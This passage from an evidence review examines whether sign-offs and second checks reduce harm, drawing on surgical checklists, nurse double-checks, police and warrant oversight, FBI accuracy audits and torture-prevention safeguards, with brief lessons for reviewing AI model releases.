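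Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39 per cent of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death fell only for patients whose teams had completed it.

The other Dutch patients give a reason to doubt this apparently strong evidence for the checklist. When teams had not used the checklist at all, the odds of death were more than 50 per cent higher than before its introduction. Not using it can hardly have made surgery that much more dangerous, so teams probably skipped it when a patient was close to death and they had no time. If so, comparing complete with incomplete checklists will make the checklist look far better than it is.

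Proper use of the checklist also seems to explain only part of the fall in complications in Norway. After the checklist was introduced, teams there used all of it in 73 per cent of operations, and 11.5 per cent of those operations led to complications, compared with 12.4 per cent of all operations in that period. The rate was therefore about 15 per cent where teams skipped some or all of the list, still well below the 19.9 per cent recorded before the checklist was introduced. Perhaps partial use did some good, but the change in the mix of patients, or some other improvement, may have lowered the rate in both groups.

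### Was it the checklist or the training?

Along with the checklist, each of the eight hospitals had a local project leader and the support of its managers. Researchers first measured how well each hospital followed basic safety steps and told the local leader where the hospital fell short. They then sent a training video, held a teleconference with the local team and visited in person. The Norwegian hospitals gave staff standardised lectures and information materials.

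In Ontario, 97 of the 101 hospitals also ran an educational programme or made some other special effort, but the province did not require team training or set a standard for it. Urbach and colleagues note that the other studies with large effects had either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer list that covered care from before surgery until discharge. They also considered whether enthusiasm mattered, assuming that the keenest hospitals would adopt the checklist first, but early adopters did no better than late ones.

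The results for individual hospitals in the original study make it even harder to say what worked. Haynes and colleagues recorded six basic safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. At one hospital (site 5 in the paper), the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. Antibiotics are known to prevent such infections, so a reminder could plausibly have helped.

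The result at Site 1 is harder to explain. Staff there were already carrying out all six steps for 94 per cent of patients, and that figure did not change. Yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, and chance does not easily explain a fall that large. The fall may have come from the introductions and briefings, which the researchers could not measure, from the extra attention the project brought, or from something unrelated that happened at the same time.

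No study described here gave one group of hospitals the training alone and another both the training and the checklist, which would be the most direct way to separate their effects. Still, a checklist introduced by committed staff, with training and feedback, probably reduces complications in at least some hospitals. Ontario's province-wide requirement to use and report a checklist had much less effect, and may have had none. The Ontario result is more relevant to deciding whether to make a check compulsory, because it comes closest to testing the requirement itself.

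Recent reviews have not settled whether the surgical checklist reduces harm. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (July 2026) links the checklist to fewer complications and deaths across many kinds of surgery. But it is a narrative review, which describes earlier studies without pooling their results, so its conclusion can't be stronger than the evidence in those studies.

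### Second checks on medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. This is closer to an ordinary sign-off than the surgical checklist is, because the second nurse has to agree before the first may give the drug.

A second check may be independent or "primed". In an independent check, the second nurse works out what the patient should receive without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as "this is the five milligrams for bed four". The second nurse then tends to look for signs that the statement is true.

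*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review led by Alain Koyama, found only 13 studies with usable figures on double-checking. None measured harm to patients. Some counted errors, such as wrong doses, while others measured only how often nurses performed the check. The reviewers rated three studies as good. Of those, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference, and one measured only whether nurses followed the rule.

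The review included three randomised trials, each with a serious weakness:

- In an Australian trial from 1992, two wards for older patients switched between single and double checks during the 46 weeks of the study, while a third double-checked throughout as a control. Staff recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one recorded error. But the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports and probably missed most errors, since other research finds mistakes in 20 to 25 per cent of doses.
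- In a trial of insulin injections on five hospital units, double-checking seemed to reduce the odds of an error by 28 per cent. Once the researchers allowed for the fact that the same nurses gave many of the injections, the reduction was 15 per cent and could have been due to chance. They had also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from medical records in the other. Nurses tend to report only some of their mistakes, so this probably favoured double-checking.
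- The third trial used a simulated patient and was a seeded-fault test, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Single nurses noticed the wrong dose in 9 per cent of cases and pairs in 33 per cent. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent. But only 43 pairs of nurses took part, and the two groups handled different drugs, so the nurses with insulin may have been more careful because it was insulin.

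In the simulation, independent checks caught both planted errors more often than primed checks did. The researchers also saw junior nurses fail to correct a more senior person's mistake, which is one of the two weaknesses of colleague review that Tetlock and Mellers describe.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors or harm. Others have since cited their review as finding that double-checking does not work. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review from October 2025, cites it for the claim that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. One sentence in the original review can be read that way, because it refers to a general "absence of effectiveness", but the studies reviewed were mostly too small or too poor to show that double-checking is ineffective.

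The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that advises hospitals on drug errors, drew a different lesson. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are lacking but still recommends judicious use of independent double checks. This is reasonable while their effect is unknown, but nurses seldom perform double checks independently.

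### How often a double check is independent

The best evidence on what nurses do in practice comes from a children's hospital in Sydney. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses on nine wards. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

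Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for more than 93 per cent of them, a success by the usual process measure. Only 36 of the doses that needed a double check, or 1 per cent, received an independent one, and almost all the other checks were primed.

For these doses, the odds ratio for an error with a double check was 0.89, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.21. This is consistent with anything from a fall of about a third in the odds of an error to a rise of about a fifth. The interval is wide partly because nurses skipped or didn't finish the check for only 231 doses, which left few for comparison. The study gives no sign that primed checks help much, but it can't rule out a useful benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because it included only 36 of them, which is far too few.

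Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it. Errors were less likely in the doses they double-checked (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95), and the errors were potentially less serious. Perhaps people check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a dose needs it. But nurses who volunteer for an extra check may also be more careful in general, and the study can't separate these explanations.

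Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. In Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine* (2020), Westbrook suggested that hospitals might protect patients better by spending some of this time on other safety measures.

In simulations, too, a check can take place and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, a 2019 study, describes 29 mistakes that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake. Resuscitations are unusually rushed, so routine checks on a ward may catch more errors.

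*Opioid Room of Horrors*, a December 2025 exercise, asked staff to prepare an opioid in a mock hospital room planted with hazards. Participants typically spotted or avoided six of the eight hazards but performed only one of the seven parts of the double check. Fewer than half checked the dose with a colleague.

These failures have causes beyond individual effort. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review from April 2026, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the main obstacles. Some nurses also think the check is unnecessary. According to the review, a record of a completed check does not show that the second nurse thought independently, or gave the check much thought.

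### When two people approve together

Banks and public authorities often require two people to approve a payment or contract. This rule, known as the four-eyes principle, is supposed to prevent dishonesty as well as mistakes, on the assumption that two people are harder to corrupt than one.

Jan Schikora, an economist at the University of Munich, questioned that assumption in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Volunteers played a bribery game in which some decided alone and others in pairs that had to agree. The pairs behaved more corruptly than the individuals. Their messages suggested that the wish to earn more money had dominated the discussion.

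The game leaves out much of what might make joint approval work in an office, such as professional reputations, the risk of prison, or a second approver who gains nothing by agreeing. It is a single experiment, so it doesn't show that joint approval usually increases corruption. But it suggests a problem when both approvers benefit from saying yes. Two executives whose bonuses depend on the same product launch may talk each other into it more easily than either would approve it alone.

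### What carries over to interrogation and AI releases

The size of the effect in medicine can't be used to predict the effect of sign-offs in interrogation or AI releases. A surgical team wants the patient to live, and the checklist helps its members do what they already meant to do. An interrogation team may want permission for the very technique a reviewer should refuse, and an AI company may lose money if it delays a model. The medical studies counted forgotten steps and wrong doses, but did not test whether a reviewer can stop a colleague who is determined to go ahead.

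Surgical teams also know much more about what to check. Earlier trials showed that antibiotics given at the right time prevent wound infections, so a checklist that gets more patients their antibiotics on time should prevent some infections. An official who approves a coercive interrogation has no comparable list of steps known to make it safe. AI developers can run many tests on a model, but they have much less evidence about which results predict harm after release.

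Harm is also easier to find after surgery than after an AI release. Most surgical complications appear within weeks, in a patient the hospital is already treating. A released model may harm someone in another country months later, and the company may never hear of it.

The warning about records does apply outside medicine. In Ontario, hospitals reported near-perfect compliance, but there was little or no measurable benefit. In Sydney, nurses completed nearly all the required checks, but almost none were independent. If an intelligence agency or an AI company reports that reviewers approved every plan on time, outsiders should still ask what the reviewers did before they signed.

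The effect in a pilot project may also be larger than the effect in wider use. The eight hospitals had local leaders, training and visits from the researchers, and the effect was much smaller when a whole province adopted the checklist. A release review that works well at a company whose staff designed it and believe in it could prevent much less harm once a regulator requires every company to have one.

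The difference between independent and primed checks also matters for AI releases. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for instance, works from reports by the company's own staff. Reviewers who start with such a report are much like a nurse who hears the answer before checking it. A company could have some reviewers test the model and write down their concerns before they read the report. The evidence that this would catch more problems is thin, since it comes mainly from a small simulation with nurses, but trying it on the next release would take little extra work.

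## Checks on police, courts and vehicles: what changed when the rules changed

A city usually changes a police rule for everyone on the same day, often because of a scandal, a lawsuit or a budget cut. It rarely introduces the rule in random order, the way the Norwegian hospitals introduced the surgical checklist. Researchers who study such a change as a natural experiment have to separate the rule's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time.

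Researchers can estimate the effect of a rule change by comparing the days just before and just after it, when little else will have changed, but this shows only the immediate effect. They can also compare the place that changed its rule with similar places that did not, which can show longer-term effects if outcomes in all of them would otherwise have followed the same trend.

### New York asks officers to explain their stops

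Under a practice called "stop, question and frisk", New York police stopped people they suspected of a crime, questioned them and sometimes searched them. They made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011. Officers recorded each stop on a form made up of tick boxes and short fields. They also had to note the details in their notebooks, but they didn't have to hand those notes in.

On 5 March 2013, the chief of patrol ordered officers to photocopy their notes, including the reasons for each stop, and give the copies to a supervisor after every shift. Officers now knew before they stopped someone that a supervisor would receive their reasons. They still didn't need permission to make the stop, so this was not quite a sign-off.

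*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) covers about 830,000 stops from 2008 to 2015 of people suspected of carrying an illegal weapon. The result of each stop is clear because the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. Before the order, officers found a weapon in about 3.5 per cent of these stops. On the day of the order, that share rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model.

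The share rose because officers made fewer stops. Mummolo's estimates of the immediate fall range from about 30 to 120 weapon stops a day, although the smallest could be due to chance. The number of stops that produced a weapon did not measurably change. For example, if officers find seven weapons in 200 stops a day, the rate is 3.5 per cent. If they then stop 100 fewer people, none of whom had a weapon, they still find seven weapons and the rate doubles to 7 per cent.

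The most obvious rival explanation is that the lawsuit over these stops may have made officers more careful. The order came one day after lawyers suing the city had asked a court to require written reasons, and the trial was about to begin. But weapon stops had already fallen sharply in 2012, possibly because of the growing controversy, and the share that found a weapon had stayed about the same. General pressure to make fewer stops therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to raise that share.

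Officers also wrote the records and could have faked the improvement. If they had relabelled fruitless weapon stops as stops for other crimes, the number of those stops should have risen, but it fell. Officers could also have left fruitless stops out of the records. Mummolo looked separately at uniformed officers, who take a greater risk when they hide a stop because the person stopped can identify them in a complaint. The improvement was nearly the same for them.

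Several of the six officers Mummolo interviewed thought supervisors were now looking for reasons to punish them. The order seems to have worked by deterring officers, without anyone having to refuse a stop.

It is less certain how long the effect lasted. The share of stops that found a weapon stayed high until the end of 2015, but by then the city had lost the lawsuit and had a new mayor and police commissioner. The number of weapons found also fell in the months and years after the order. Mummolo could not rule out that the order contributed to this, which would be a drawback, though homicides did not jump when it took effect. He also found no evidence that the order closed the gap between racial groups in how often stops found a weapon. The data come from one city, and Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) notes that other police departments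 would need to test the idea.

### Reports on pointing a gun

Almost all American police agencies require a report when an officer fires a gun. In 2013, only about 46 per cent required one each time an officer drew a gun, according to Police Magazine's *Researchers Argue Agencies Can Reduce Shootings by Requiring Officers to File Reports* (2017).

Jennings and Rubado (2017), in *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force*, combined data on fatal police shootings with information about each agency's rules and the community it served. One rule, requiring officers to file a report if they pointed a gun at someone but did not fire, was associated with a significantly lower rate of deaths.

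This cross-sectional study compares different agencies instead of following the same agencies before and after they adopt a rule. Agencies that require the report may also train their officers better, or have chiefs who care more about avoiding deaths. The researchers could adjust for the make-up of the community, but that does not remove differences in how well agencies are run. Jennings and Rubado call their evidence "suggestive". Their interviews with police officials suggested that the agencies most committed to good practice may be the ones that choose this rule.

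Testing several rules at once also makes a chance finding more likely. With ten useless rules, each tested at the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one will appear to matter. A study that followed agencies as they adopted the report would be more convincing, but it would need many agencies, because most have too few fatal shootings to show a trend.

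### New Jersey stops inspecting cars

Compulsory vehicle inspections are a safety sign-off familiar to millions of people. An inspector checks the car for dangerous defects, and the owner may keep using it only if it passes. Massachusetts was the first state to introduce these inspections, in 1926, and many others followed, but several have since dropped them. New Jersey ended its safety inspections in 2010 and kept only its emissions tests, to save about $12 million a year (Insurance Journal, 2014).

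Hoagland and Woolley (2018), in *It's No Accident*, examined whether more people died as a result. They used a national register of fatal crashes from 2000 to 2015 that records whether a mechanical failure contributed to each crash. This let them exclude deaths that no inspection would have prevented, such as those caused only by drunk driving or speeding. They also counted cars by the state where they were registered, because a badly maintained New Jersey car can crash in Pennsylvania.

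No single state was a good match for New Jersey, so the researchers built a "synthetic New Jersey", a weighted average of states that had kept their inspections. They computed the weights that made this average follow New Jersey's record before 2010 as closely as possible. For yearly deaths linked to car failure, the weights were about 41 per cent Massachusetts, 32 per cent Virginia and 26 per cent Rhode Island. After 2010, the synthetic New Jersey estimates what would have happened if inspections had continued.

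Compared with the synthetic New Jersey, the real one had no significant rise in deaths linked to car failure or in the share of fatal crashes in which a car had failed. Hoagland and Woolley then repeated the analysis for other states as if each had ended its inspections in the same year. New Jersey's result was well within the range of results for those states.

The federal "Cash for Clunkers" scheme might have hidden an increase in deaths, because in the summer of 2009 it paid people to replace old cars with newer ones, which were probably safer. But it covered the whole country, and New Jersey's drivers did not buy more new cars under it than drivers in the comparison states. It also seems mostly to have brought forward purchases that people would have made within the next year.

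This is fairly good evidence that inspections were not preventing large numbers of deaths, but it can't exclude a small benefit. The synthetic New Jersey matched the real one well from year to year but poorly from month to month, as expected when monthly numbers are small. If car failure contributes to 20 fatal crashes in a state in a typical year, chance alone will often move that number by four or five in either direction, which could hide a 10% rise for many years. The register also leaves out nonfatal crashes.

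Vehicle malfunctions accounted for roughly 2 per cent of all crashes in New Jersey both before and after the change, according to Insurance Journal. Its 2015 article *Car Safety Tickets on Rise in New Jersey* reported that police later wrote about 39 per cent more tickets for damaged windscreens and 10 per cent more for worn tyres, but fewer for faulty brakes. Cars may have deteriorated in some ways, or police may have started looking harder for defects because nobody else was checking.

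Inspections may also have become less useful over time. Hoagland and Woolley report that older studies tended to find that inspections saved lives, while newer ones tended to find that they did not. A possible reason is that cars have become more reliable, which leaves fewer dangerous defects to find. One exception to the pattern is Crain's *Vehicle Safety Inspection Systems* (1980), an older study that found no benefit and concluded that random checks worked at least as well as yearly or twice-yearly ones and cost less.

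Texas ended most of its vehicle safety inspections in 2025. It has far more cars than New Jersey, so a Texas study using the same method should be able to detect a smaller effect once several years of crash records exist.

### How long Utah judges spend on a warrant

In the United States, police usually need a judge's permission to search a home. An officer writes a sworn statement, called an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it shows "probable cause", a reasonable basis for expecting to find evidence of a crime. This is a full sign-off because the officer must give written reasons to an outside reviewer and cannot search until the reviewer agrees.

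Utah handles warrant applications through an electronic system that records when a judge opens each one and when the judge decides. For *Unwarranted Warrants* (2025), de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley obtained the records of 33,465 applications made between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges eventually approved 98 per cent of them, and approved more than 93 per cent on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within a minute of opening it.

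After accounting for length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or only partly read at least half of the approved applications. They asked judges for innocent explanations, such as familiar standard wording or routine requests to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, and the result was much the same after allowing for these. They also read a random sample of approved applications and found some that were too vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors.

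The electronic system does not seem to have caused the haste. De Figueiredo and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which researchers observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. According to Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review recent work, the problems in Utah are likely to exist in other states. The Utah Judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the Utah study contained inaccuracies and methodological problems.

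The study of Utah's records can't show how many wrongful searches the warrant requirement prevents, because it doesn't compare searches made under a warrant with similar searches that needed none. The requirement may have some effect even when judges barely read the applications, since an officer with a weak case may decide not to make it under oath.

Giving judges more time would not solve every problem either, because a judge who reads every word of a warrant application still has only the officer's account. De Figueiredo and colleagues discuss the 2020 raid in Louisville in which police shot and killed Breonna Taylor, who was not a suspect. The judge reportedly signed five warrants in 12 minutes, but investigators also found that police had lied in the application.

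### What a 98 per cent approval rate means

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers do not look, or that applicants have learned to file only sound requests. The rate alone cannot distinguish between them. The share of applications that reviewers refuse is

*refused = u·s + (1 − u)·f*

where u is the share of applications that are unsound, s is the detection rate, and f is the share of sound applications that reviewers wrongly refuse. The formula assumes that they refuse every application they recognise as unsound. Very different values can give the same answer. In each row of the table, reviewers receive 1,000 applications and approve 980.

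| Unsound applications | Detection rate | Sound applications refused | Unsound applications approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| 200 | 10% | 0 | 180 |
| 200 | 2% (refusals at random) | 16 | 196 |

An investigator has several ways to tell these cases apart.

Review times help a little in judging how carefully a document was checked. Someone who approves a 20-page document in 40 seconds has not read it, but someone who spends an hour on it may still miss the problem.

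Comparing reviewers is more informative. In some Utah districts, one judge was 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve an application than a colleague. If both received similar applications, either the stricter judge was refusing sound ones or the more lenient judge was approving unsound ones. The comparison is unreliable if officers take their weaker cases to the more lenient judge, so it works best where a court assigns applications at random.

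A researcher could then look at what the searches found, as Mummolo did with the New York stops. If strict judges reject weak requests, the searches they approve should turn up the expected evidence more often than those approved by lenient judges. If the results are the same, the extra refusals are probably not removing the weakest cases. Utah's system also holds the reports police file after a search, so such a study may be possible.

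The most direct method is to recheck the work, either by having independent experts review a random sample of approved applications without knowing who approved them, or by having the court agree to a seeded-fault test, in which some deliberately defective applications are mixed in with the real ones. Rechecking also needs to cover the evidence behind an application, since an affidavit can be persuasive but false.

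### The FBI's accuracy checks

The US Department of Justice (DOJ) has checked its own investigators in that way. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can ask a special court for permission to secretly monitor or search a suspected spy or terrorist. The suspect is not there to dispute the facts, and usually never gets a chance to later, so the judges depend heavily on the FBI to state them accurately.

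After the court complained about errors in 75 applications, the FBI introduced an accuracy sign-off, known as the Woods Procedures, in 2001. The agent on the case must compile a file with a document supporting every factual claim in the application, then sign a form confirming that the file does so. A supervisor reviews the file and signs too, and an official at headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can check. Senior officials must also approve the application before it reaches a judge.

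In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general reported significant errors or omissions in all four applications to monitor one American during the FBI's "Crossfire Hurricane" investigation. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 other applications from eight field offices, all of which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved, to find out whether this case was unusual.

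The FBI could not find the original file for four of the 29. The other 25 all had apparent errors or claims without proper support, initially averaging about 20 per application. The FBI resolved some of these by finding the missing documents elsewhere. After its own review, the department told the court it had found 209 errors in 27 of the applications. The auditors also learned that at least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications between 2015 and 2020 had a missing or incomplete file.

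Most of the errors were probably minor, and many were wrong dates or small departures from the source. The department classed only four as material, meaning relevant to whether the court should approve the application. In one of these, the application included a suspect's statement of support for an organisation but left out evidence that he had made it to provoke the police. The department concluded that none of the errors had undermined the court's decisions. But it was judging its own mistakes, and the inspector general took no position on how serious they were. One error that the department did not consider material placed a suspect's trip in a country of concern when he had been on another continent.

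The audit is strong evidence that the supervisors' signatures were unreliable. Supervisors had certified that the files supported every fact, but the files generally contained no sign of how thoroughly they had checked. The auditors thought the main cause was that the FBI and the department had put too little emphasis on this review. The many later approvals could not make up for poor checking, because the senior officials and judges mostly relied on the facts that the agent and supervisor had certified.

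The procedure's benefit is harder to measure. The auditors had no comparable applications prepared without the Woods Procedures, which may have prevented many errors even though they missed 209. The auditors also did not choose the 29 applications at random, so the error rate may be different in the rest. The FBI and the department introduced new accuracy rules in July 2021. A second audit using the same method on a random sample of later applications could show whether errors had become less common.

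### Writing reasons is not enough

Having to write down their reasons does not seem to have been enough to change how officers in New York behaved. They already had to note the details of each stop before 2013, and the lawyers suing the city argued that many had ignored this rule. The order added a requirement that the notes go to a supervisor every day, and officers changed their behaviour at once.

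Utah's officers must give their reasons in writing and under oath before they act, but judges often seem to skim them. FBI agents had to document every claim, but they could often get a supervisor to sign a file that did not support the application. Together with the New York case, these examples suggest that written reasons do more good when the writer expects someone to read them and object to bad ones. They don't prove that the written requirement is useless, since we don't know what police or agents would have done without it.

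New York's officers could also easily skip a doubtful stop without penalty, and they still had a strong incentive to find illegal guns, which brought prestige. An FBI agent who drops a doubtful claim may lose the whole application, so the same written requirement might have less effect on people who badly want approval.

In 2019, some groups in Utah proposed requiring judges to explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Judges would find it harder to approve an application they had not read, but they could still paste in a standard paragraph. Utah could first try the rule in a few randomly chosen districts and have someone outside the court read a sample of the explanations. If the share of searches that find the expected evidence rises in those districts and not in the others, the rule probably has an effect beyond the added paperwork.

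## Interrogation safeguards compared across countries and tested in experiments

Police and intelligence officers usually question suspects out of public view, so abuse is easy to hide. To make that harder, treaties and human rights bodies ask governments to involve outsiders soon after an arrest, for example by having police tell the suspect's family and let the suspect see a lawyer and a doctor. These safeguards are meant to prevent much the same harm as an interrogation sign-off, although they are not sign-offs, because none of the outsiders has to approve the interrogation. Researchers have compared the use of these safeguards with how much torture took place.

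### Scoring torture in 16 countries

Richard Carver and Lisa Handley led the main study and published it as a book, *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). The Association for the Prevention of Torture, a Geneva organisation that promotes these safeguards, commissioned and paid for the research. In an article of the same title, Carver writes that he and Handley took the work only after the association guaranteed their complete independence.

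The study covers 16 countries: Argentina, Chile, Ethiopia, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kyrgyzstan, Norway, Peru, the Philippines, South Africa, Tunisia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. Researchers scored each country for every year from 1985 to 2014, which gave 480 country-years.

Carver and Handley scored 66 preventive measures for each country-year, giving a measure 0 if it was absent, 1 if partly in effect and 2 if fully in effect. Most of the measures belong to four groups: safeguards in detention, the prosecution of torturers, the monitoring of police stations and prisons, and the handling of complaints. Carver and Handley divided each group into law and practice and added up the scores to make eight indices. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Yes, Torture Prevention Works* (2016) reprints the full list of measures.

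Torture itself was harder to score. Existing indices relied on the text of annual reports by Amnesty International or the US State Department, which describe known cases. An open country can therefore look worse than a secretive one, and on one of these indices torture was far more common in the United Kingdom than in Ethiopia. Governments also tend to start recording torture when they decide to stop it, so official figures can rise while torture falls. Carver and Handley's teams checked the annual reports against other documents, statistics and interviews, and then gave each country-year a score from 0 to 5:

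*torture score = frequency (0 to 3) + 1 if torture occurs across the whole country + 1 if most of it is especially severe*

A country scores 5 if torture is routine, especially severe and nationwide, and 1 if it is occasional, less severe and limited to one region. The researchers judged severity by the methods used, how long the torture lasted and how often officers repeated or combined methods.

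### What went with less torture

A correlation of −1 would mean that torture scores fell in perfect step as an index rose, and 0 would mean no such relationship. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of variation in torture scores that each index statistically accounts for on its own. These shares overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Index | Correlation with torture | Variation matched |
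|---|---|---|
| Detention practice | −0.763 | 58% |
| Prosecution practice | −0.558 | 31% |
| Monitoring practice | −0.457 | 21% |
| Prosecution law | −0.198 | 4% |

Carver and Handley then put the indices into one regression to estimate how torture varies with each index when the others stay the same. They also controlled for democracy, armed conflict, economic development and population size. Detention practice was the only preventive index with a statistically significant link to less torture. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect, except perhaps where they could compel evidence and refer cases for prosecution.

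The researchers scored law and practice separately because a government can ratify a treaty without changing anything in its police stations. Some scholars have argued that torture can even increase after a government ratifies a treaty against it. In all four groups, the law came closer to international standards than practice did, and this decoupling was greatest for prosecution. The Philippines, for instance, had passed a law against torture but had not prosecuted anyone under it.

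Laws may still reduce torture even though the correlations for law are weak. A law can do so only by changing what officers do, and the practice index already captures that change. A law that nearly every country has also cannot explain why some have more torture than others. The law in every country studied guarantees suspects a lawyer, but in most countries a lawyer is seldom present from the first hour or during questioning. In International Law Observer, Carver quotes the book's conclusion that the most effective safeguards, those that apply before a suspect is charged, are the weakest standards in international law.

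### The first hours after arrest

Avoiding unofficial detention had the strongest link with less torture of any single measure. When police hold someone in a private flat or an abandoned factory, lawyers and inspectors don't know where to find the detainee. Among the safeguards for people in official custody, telling the family and giving access to a lawyer had the strongest links with less torture, closely followed by a prompt examination by an independent doctor.

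Each of these safeguards gives someone outside the police a reason to ask about the detainee. A family that knows about an arrest can find a lawyer, and officers who expect a doctor's visit know the doctor may record injuries. Timing also matters. In Hungary, police often questioned people informally before opening a case, and until then they had no duty to tell relatives.

A lawyer's presence may also deter abuse, even if the legal advice makes no difference to the case. The study's chapter on the United Kingdom describes dramatic improvements in detention practice as the law changed. But these improvements can't all be attributed to the new laws, because over the same period police discipline improved, and officers learned new ways to interview suspects and came to rely less on confessions.

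The detention practice index also includes measures other than outside checks. One of its ten questions is how much criminal cases depend on confessions, and another is whether police, guards and doctors have been trained to prevent torture. Officers who can solve crimes in other ways have less reason to use force. When Soviet investigators left Georgia and Kyrgyzstan, their replacements did not know how to investigate crimes, and torture increased. In Kyrgyzstan it also rose towards the end of each month, when police were trying to meet their targets for solved cases. Under the hierarchy of controls, dropping the target would remove part of the hazard, while a lawyer's visit only guards against it. The correlation of −0.763 covers both kinds of measure.

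### Outside checks and inside approval

None of the 66 questions is about whether a superior had to approve an interrogation plan, so the study can't show whether headquarters approval reduces torture. Its favorable result for outside safeguards does not apply to approvals given inside the interrogating body.

A superior who reviews an interrogation plan often wants the same confession or intelligence as the team that wrote it, unlike the detainee's lawyer and family. The superior also sees a description of what the team intends to do. A doctor who examines the detainee can find injuries that no plan mentioned, which makes it harder for officers to depart from the approved plan unnoticed.

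In Israel, an official inquiry, the Landau Report, found that the security service Shin Bet had consistently lied to the courts when it denied using physical force in interrogations. Senior staff had approved this position. The case shows that requiring superiors' consent protects detainees only if those superiors are willing to refuse, though one case doesn't show that superiors usually approve abuse or its concealment.

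The safeguard in the study most like a sign-off is the duty to bring a detainee promptly before a judge, who can order the person's release. This duty was also associated with less torture. It too is an outside check. Several country chapters describe judges who ignored allegations of abuse and relied on the confession.

### How far to trust the correlations

The 480 country-years contain much less information than 480 separate countries would, because a country's police behave much the same from one year to the next. By a simple calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for monitoring practice would run from about −0.52 to −0.38 if every country-year were independent. If 30 years in one country gave no more information than a single observation, it would run from −0.78 to +0.05, and chance could explain the result. The correct interval is somewhere between these two. Detention practice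 has a clear association even under the second assumption, with an interval from −0.91 to −0.43.

Time trends also affect the simple correlations. Over the 30 years, all eight indices rose and the average torture score fell. Two things that move steadily in opposite directions will correlate even if neither affects the other.

The same researchers gathered each country's information on both safeguards and torture. A researcher who believed that the police had reformed might have scored both more favourably in years when the evidence was unclear. Colleagues reviewed the torture scores, especially where they changed, which should have reduced this bias but may not have removed it.

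The most serious difficulty is that torture might have fallen even without access to lawyers, because some governments had political reasons to end it. Turkey wanted to join the European Union, Chile was rebuilding its democracy, and politicians in Northern Ireland wanted to end decades of conflict. A government with such a motive may let lawyers into police stations and also order its officers to stop torturing people. The regression controlled for how democratic a country was, but that is a poor measure of how much its leaders wanted to end torture. India, for example, was a democracy with a high level of torture throughout the period.

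Cause may also run the other way, since officers who have already stopped beating suspects have less reason to keep the lawyer outside.

### Do the safeguards work separately?

Petersen (2018), a doctor and former vice-chair of the United Nations body that inspects places of detention, praised the study in *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* but disputed several of its methods and conclusions. His main objection was that Carver and Handley ranked safeguards as if each worked alone, when the effect of each depends on the others. A medical report protects nobody if no prosecutor acts on it, and a complaints office will receive few complaints if guards punish the people who complain.

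He suggested that monitoring may have reduced torture by improving detention practice. For example, inspectors' reports might lead the police to admit lawyers, whose presence then reduces torture. A regression that holds access to lawyers constant would show no effect from the inspections, even though they led to the reduction.

Carver and Handley replied that their regression had examined how the measures interact, and that governments can introduce safeguards without prompting from monitors, as the United Kingdom did. They also thought that a theory in which everything affects everything else gives campaigners little practical guidance. This complaint is fair but doesn't answer the objection. A regression with several indices estimates what each adds separately, so researchers would also need to test the combination to learn whether lawyers do more good where prosecutors are active.

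The study's own material supports Petersen. Its chapter on the United Kingdom concludes that detention safeguards, effective investigation and independent monitoring can largely eliminate the risk of torture when they operate together with enough resources. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, Carver and Handley also stress that many improvements in detention safeguards began with monitoring bodies' reports. OpenGlobalRights' *Torture prevention works but only with right ingredients* reports that Carver has since said the study probably underestimates monitoring's indirect effect. The low ranking of monitoring is therefore a poor reason to cut it.

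### Averages that hide good practice

Petersen also argued that combining good and bad monitoring in one analysis hides what the best monitoring can do. He compared it to adding one cup of boiling water to 15 cups at 20 degrees. The mixture is at 25 degrees, and nobody could tell from it that one cup had been boiling.

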